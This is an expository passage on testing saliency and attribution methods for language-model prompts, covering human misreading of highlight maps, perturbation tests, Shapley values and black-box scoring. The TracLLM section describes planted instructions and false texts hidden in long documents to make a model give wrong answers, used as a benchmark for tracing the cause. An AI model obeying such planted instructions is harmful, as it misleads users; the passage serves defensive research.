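Readers can also misunderstand an accurate saliency map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with words coloured to show their importance. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main study the colours were random, so any consistent difference in ratings between words with the same colour had to come from the readers or the display.

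Across 7,500 ratings, people tended to rate short words as less important than their colour indicated. They gave higher ratings in short sentences and to words with strong sentiment. Capitalisation, a word's grammatical role and how many sentences the person had already seen also affected the ratings. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), confirmed the effects of word length, capitalisation, grammatical role and order with Wikipedia texts, using both random colours and SHAP scores.

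Part of the problem is visual, since a long word fills a larger area with colour. Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings, which reduced how much ratings changed during the experiment.

Readers may also assume that the model reasons as they do. Someone might discount a highlighted punctuation mark because punctuation wouldn't have influenced their own decision. A table of mean scores for each segment avoids the effects of colour and word length, but readers can still make this assumption. If prompt tokens score higher than the test sentence, a reader may picture the model carefully following the question, even though much of the score could come from field names.

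## Testing a split by changing the prompt

We can check a saliency split by changing one segment of the prompt, running the model again and measuring how much its answer changes. If the instructions have three times the saliency of the test input, changing the instructions should usually affect the answer more than changing the test input does. The result depends a lot on the kind of change and on whether other text in the prompt can substitute for the changed segment.

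### Ways to change a segment

Let $D(x)$ be the logit for "0" minus the logit for "1" on prompt $x$. The effect of a segment $S$ is

$$\Delta_S = D(x) - D(x_{S \to S'})$$

where $S'$ is whatever takes the segment's place.

| Change | What takes the segment's place |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Masking | Neutral filler, such as spaces or zero vectors |
| Replacement | Text with the same role from another item |
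| Swap | The matching segment of a second prompt, which receives this one in return |

Accuracy is a coarser measure than $D$, because $D$ can fall a lot before the label changes. Accuracy can also stay the same while many labels change, if equal numbers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. But accuracy can be measured for models that return only text.

Deletion is the simplest change, but it often produces a prompt unlike the model's usual input. Without its question, the grammaticality prompt reads "SENTENCE: I'm glad I saw anybody. QUESTION: ANSWER:". The broken layout might lead the model to answer with a word instead of a digit, which would lower the logit for "0". Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text closer together. Replacing the question with spaces can preserve the length, but a line of spaces is just as unusual.

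Replacing the sentence with another one from the same dataset avoids most of this. The prompt still looks normal, and any change in $D$ comes from the differences between the two sentences, which are usually what we care about when we ask whether a model used its input. One replacement isn't enough, because replacing one ungrammatical sentence with another may leave $D$ unchanged even if the model used both. We should average over many replacements, or choose ones with the opposite label.

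Replacement is also limited, because "ANSWER:" is the same in every item and the dataset contains nothing to replace it with. A researcher could try "LABEL:" instead, but that would measure the effect of rewording the field name, which may be tiny even if the model would fail without one.

### Planted shortcuts

To find out whether a saliency method picks the right tokens, we need a model for which we already know them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposed creating such a model for text classification by planting a shortcut in the training data. Suppose we add a made-up word to some training reviews and label them all positive. If the trained classifier then classifies every review containing that word as positive, the word should be at or near the top of the saliency ranking.

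The paper used this protocol and two metrics to compare many configurations of the four most popular saliency methods. Configurations that earlier work had dismissed sometimes did better than supposedly superior ones. A method's reputation from other tests is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds a shortcut.

A planted word is easy to detect in one respect, because a single token decides the label. An instruction spreads its effect over several tokens, and that effect depends on the input. Planting an instruction is a closer equivalent for prompts and requires no training.

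### Planted instructions in long documents

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in long documents and tested whether various methods could find them. Each instruction was to give a specific wrong answer to a specific question. They inserted the instruction at five random places in a document, cut the document into 100-word passages, and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. In a second experiment, they added five texts with false information to a database from which the model received 50 texts per question.

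Their gradient score is close to that of Lu and colleagues. They took the gradient of the whole output's probability instead of one logit, computed its L1 norm at each token, and added up the norms in each passage. A sum and a mean rank passages of equal length nearly the same way, so the choice between them matters little in the first experiment.

The table shows precision, the share of the named passages that were malicious, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset from each experiment (MuSiQue and NQ).

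| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Seconds per output | Precision, false texts | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient norms | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leaving out one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
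| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

The gradient scores did about as well as random guessing. The MuSiQue documents average 11,214 words, or about 112 passages, and the precision and recall figures imply that about six of those were malicious. Picking passages at random would therefore give a precision of about 0.05, or at most 0.10 in the second experiment. Gradients did clearly better than chance on only one of the six datasets, HotpotQA, where their precision was 0.33.

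Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts, but repetition could also be responsible. When a document contains five copies of an instruction, the model still gives the wrong answer after one copy is removed, so the output may hardly respond to small changes in any one of them. Leaving out one passage at a time failed for this reason, even though it measures a real change in the model's behaviour. Running the gradient method on documents with a single copy would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparison always uses five.

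The result is a strong reason to distrust summed gradient norms for ranking passages in long documents. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 prompts, which were far shorter.

### Redundant and joint causes

A removal test can also be wrong about causes, as the failure of leaving out one passage shows. Suppose the output is 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and that two texts could be responsible for the answer.

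| Score for each text | Either text is enough | Both texts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only that text | 1 | 0 |
| Drop when we leave that text out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages the change from adding a text over all the orders in which we could add them. For a set $N$ of $n$ texts and an output $v$, the value for text $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

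Two segments of an ordinary prompt can be redundant, or they can both be necessary. The solved examples and the question may each be enough to make the model answer with a digit, so deleting either one would have little effect. The question and the test sentence are both necessary for a sensible judgement. A researcher who deletes one segment at a time would conclude that the sentence matters and the examples don't. Shapley values give credit to the segments in both cases but don't distinguish between the cases, so it helps to also report the effect of removing pairs of segments.

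Scoring each passage on its own did well in the table because every planted instruction worked by itself. Wang and colleagues also planted two texts that worked only together, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. On GPT-4o-mini, the single-passage method found 14% of the malicious texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

TracLLM divides the passages into groups, scores each group with a removal method, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is one passage. It also averages only the largest 20% of the changes that a group makes, because a text that works only in combination with others has no effect in most orderings of the texts. Deleting the five passages it identified reduced the attacks' success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%, which is good evidence that it had found the cause.

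### Removal tests on shorter prompts

Gradients can do better than other methods on short prompts, as they did in the token-zeroing test by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues. Feng and colleagues found a smaller advantage for gradients, or none.

They used 11 sets of grammar items like those of Yin and Neubig. Each item has a beginning such as "Amanda was respected by some", a target word ("waitresses") and an alternative ("picture"). In one test, they replaced every token with a space and put the real tokens back in steps of 20%, starting with the highest-scoring. In the other, they started with the full text and removed the highest-scoring tokens first. They measured the probability of the target relative to the alternative, so 50% means the two are equally likely. A good ranking should give a high average in the first test and a low one in the second. Here are the results for GPT-J.

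| Method | Putting tokens back | Removing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout (combines attention weights across layers) | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| Token Distribution Dynamics, forward | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| Token Distribution Dynamics, backward | 70.6% | 54.1% |

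The gradient methods were barely distinguishable from attention rollout. The main comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of them were.

Token Distribution Dynamics is the paper's own method. The backward version runs the model on the last token alone, then on the last two, and so on. If $r_i$ is the target's probability minus the alternative's when the text starts at token $i$, that token's score is

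$$c_i = r_i - r_{i+1}$$

This is a removal test that uses the same two words as the evaluation, so we should expect it to do well. The forward version needs only one run and still beat the gradients. It computes the two words' probabilities at every position in the full text and scores each token by how much the difference between them changes there.

When these scores are summed over a segment, the intermediate terms cancel, so the backward total for tokens $a$ to $b$ is $r_a - r_{b+1}$, which takes only two runs. But the two versions could give opposite splits for the grammaticality prompt. Right after the test sentence, the model has little reason to output a digit, so the forward difference between "0" and "1" is close to zero. It becomes large only after "ANSWER:", which would get nearly all the credit. The backward version starts with "ANSWER:" and adds the question and then the sentence,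 so the sentence would get credit for determining which digit is more likely.

Gradients did better in a more practical test. Feng and colleagues took 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text from GPT-2 and blanked out the 15% of tokens that each method scored highest. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.49 to 0.24 with the contrastive gradient norm and to 0.20 with Token Distribution Dynamics. The gradient norm therefore achieved most of the reduction that Token Distribution Dynamics did, though offensive words in a prompt are probably easier to find than the parts of an instruction that matter.

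Nguyen and colleagues compared gradient methods by how well each method's top tokens steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthful and harmless answers. Average accuracy over three datasets was 50.1% without steering.

| How they chose the tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradients | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.8% |

Random tokens produced over a quarter of the gain from integrated gradients, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on saliency. The rest suggests that averaging gradients over several inputs helps, although SmoothGrad slightly beat integrated gradients on one dataset. These are accuracies after steering, and a token could help with steering without explaining the original answer.

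Results in the same paper support using a contrastive target, which gave 47.4% on a truthfulness test, compared with 45.3% for targeting one answer at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59.9% and 57.0%.

### Scoring segments without gradients

Closed models such as GPT-4o rule out gradients, but methods that change the text need only the outputs, and several work directly on segments.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, mask one segment at a time to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. They call their system Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Rules split the prompt at headings, list items and similar markers, and a language model then merges fragments and splits run-on clauses. Leaving out a term that carries over scores from earlier rounds, the score for segment $u_k$ of prompt $p$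 is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{E}} \big[ L(p \setminus u_k, x, y) - L(p, x, y) \big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\mathcal{E}$ contains only items that the model got wrong.

This restriction makes the score unsuitable for measuring reliance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, as in the paper's example, the full prompt has a loss of 1 on every item in $\mathcal{E}$. Masking a segment can only leave the loss at 1 or reduce it to 0. The score can therefore identify segments that cause mistakes but not segments that produce right answers. For a saliency check, we would include the correct items too. The system also samples answers at a temperature of 1, so some answers would change even if we ran the same prompt twice. We would have to subtract the rate of these changes from the effect of masking.

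Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as a version of LIME that removes random sets of passages, with 64 altered prompts by default. Its linear model has one weight per passage, so it can't represent an effect that occurs only when two passages are both present. It can only give each passage part of the credit.

The number of model runs these methods need depends on the number of segments. This table gives the runs needed for one item, assuming that the software returns probabilities.

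| Method | 4 segments | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (needs the weights) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Leaving out each segment | 5 | 201 |
| Replacing each segment 10 times | 41 | 2,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | 2²⁰⁰ |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | About 80 | About 4,000 |
| ContextCite, default setting | 64 | 64 |

A prompt with four segments has only 16 combinations of present and missing segments, so we can compute its Shapley values by running all of them. This takes less compute than any sampling scheme in the table. The same runs also give the effects of pairs and larger groups of segments. To avoid strange prompts, we can fill the missing segments with text from other items instead of leaving them empty.

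If a closed model returns only text, we have to estimate probabilities by sampling, which multiplies the cost. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this for single words. They ask GPT-4 for close synonyms of each word, substitute them one at a time, and sample answers to the original and altered prompts (40 of each in their example code). They convert the answers to vectors and compute the energy distance

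$$E = 2A - B - C$$

where $A$ is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each group. If the only possible answers are two digits, and we count different digits as a distance of 1, this simplifies to $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of "0" before and after the change. A fall from 80% to 50% gives 0.18.

Scoring a 100-word prompt with three synonyms per word would take 12,040 sampled answers. The paper describing the method leaves scores for whole phrases or sentences to future work, partly because the effects of words in the same phrase aren't independent.

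They don't compare the method with others, and its reliability is uncertain. When they ranked the words of a prompt for seven models, the correlation between two models' rankings was never above 0.44, and it was 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take this as a sign that the method detects real differences between models. But noisy scores would also give low correlations. Repeating the ranking on one model with new synonyms would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

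### A test of the 2024 claim

Lu and colleagues concluded that prompt text is more relevant to the output than the test input is. We could test this by pairing each of several instructions with each of several inputs. Film reviews are a better choice than grammaticality for this test, because GPT-JT did no better than guessing on grammaticality.

The instructions should include rewordings and a version with the options reversed, so that 0 means positive instead of negative. In this invented example, each cell gives $D$, the logit for "0" minus the logit for "1".

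| Instruction | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: (0) negative, (1) positive | 3 | -2 |
| Reworded, same options | 2 | -2 |
| Reversed: (0) positive, (1) negative | -3 | 2 |

Replacing the review changes $D$ by 5, 4 and 5 in the three rows, or 4.7 on average. Replacing the standard instruction with the reworded one changes it by 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Replacing it with the reversed one changes it by 6 and 4, an average of 5. The review's share of the two average changes added together is 90% when the instruction is reworded and 48% when it is reversed.

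A saliency split for the standard prompt gives only one share, so it can't match both. This is a problem for the 2024 claim, because "more relevant" has no definite meaning until we specify the other instructions and inputs. A researcher should specify the kind of change before running the test. It would also help to report the effects separately instead of dividing up the variance in $D$, since 96% of the variance in the standard and reversed rows comes from the combination of instruction and review.

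The design must also rule out other explanations for a high prompt score. Every instruction should appear both before and after the review, and the instructions and reviews should have the same number of tokens. Field names should form their own segment. Replacing the instruction with a neutral sentence of the same length in some prompts would show how much saliency any text gets in that position. Solved examples would contradict the reversed options, so the simplest solution is to leave them out and use a current open-weight model that can do the task without them. A separate test of GPT-JT could include examples and use only the reworded instructions.

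For each prompt, we would compute the 2024 score, its contrastive version, and integrated gradients of $D$. We would also use the first-order estimate for rewritten inputs to predict how $D$ changes when we replace one review with another that has the same number of tokens. Unlike a norm, this prediction accounts for how much the text changes. If it also fails, the gradients are too local to explain the effect of a replacement.

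Ten instructions, 200 reviews and two orders make 4,000 prompts, each needing one forward pass and one backward pass for a plain gradient. The replacement effects need no further runs, because every replacement is already another cell in the grid. We could then test whether, under a single instruction, replacing the reviews with the largest saliency shares also changes $D$ the most. That avoids the differences between datasets that made the published correlation with sensitivity hard to interpret. We should compute the error bars by resampling whole reviews and whole instructions, since cells that share either aren't independent.

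The claim would hold for a given model and kind of change if the instruction had both the higher contrastive saliency and the larger measured effect in both orders. If the segment closer to the answer had the higher saliency in each order, while the measured effects stayed the same, the 2024 gap would mostly reflect position. If the instruction had the higher saliency for the logit of "0" but not for $D$, the prompt's high score would mainly show that the model needs to be told to answer with a digit.
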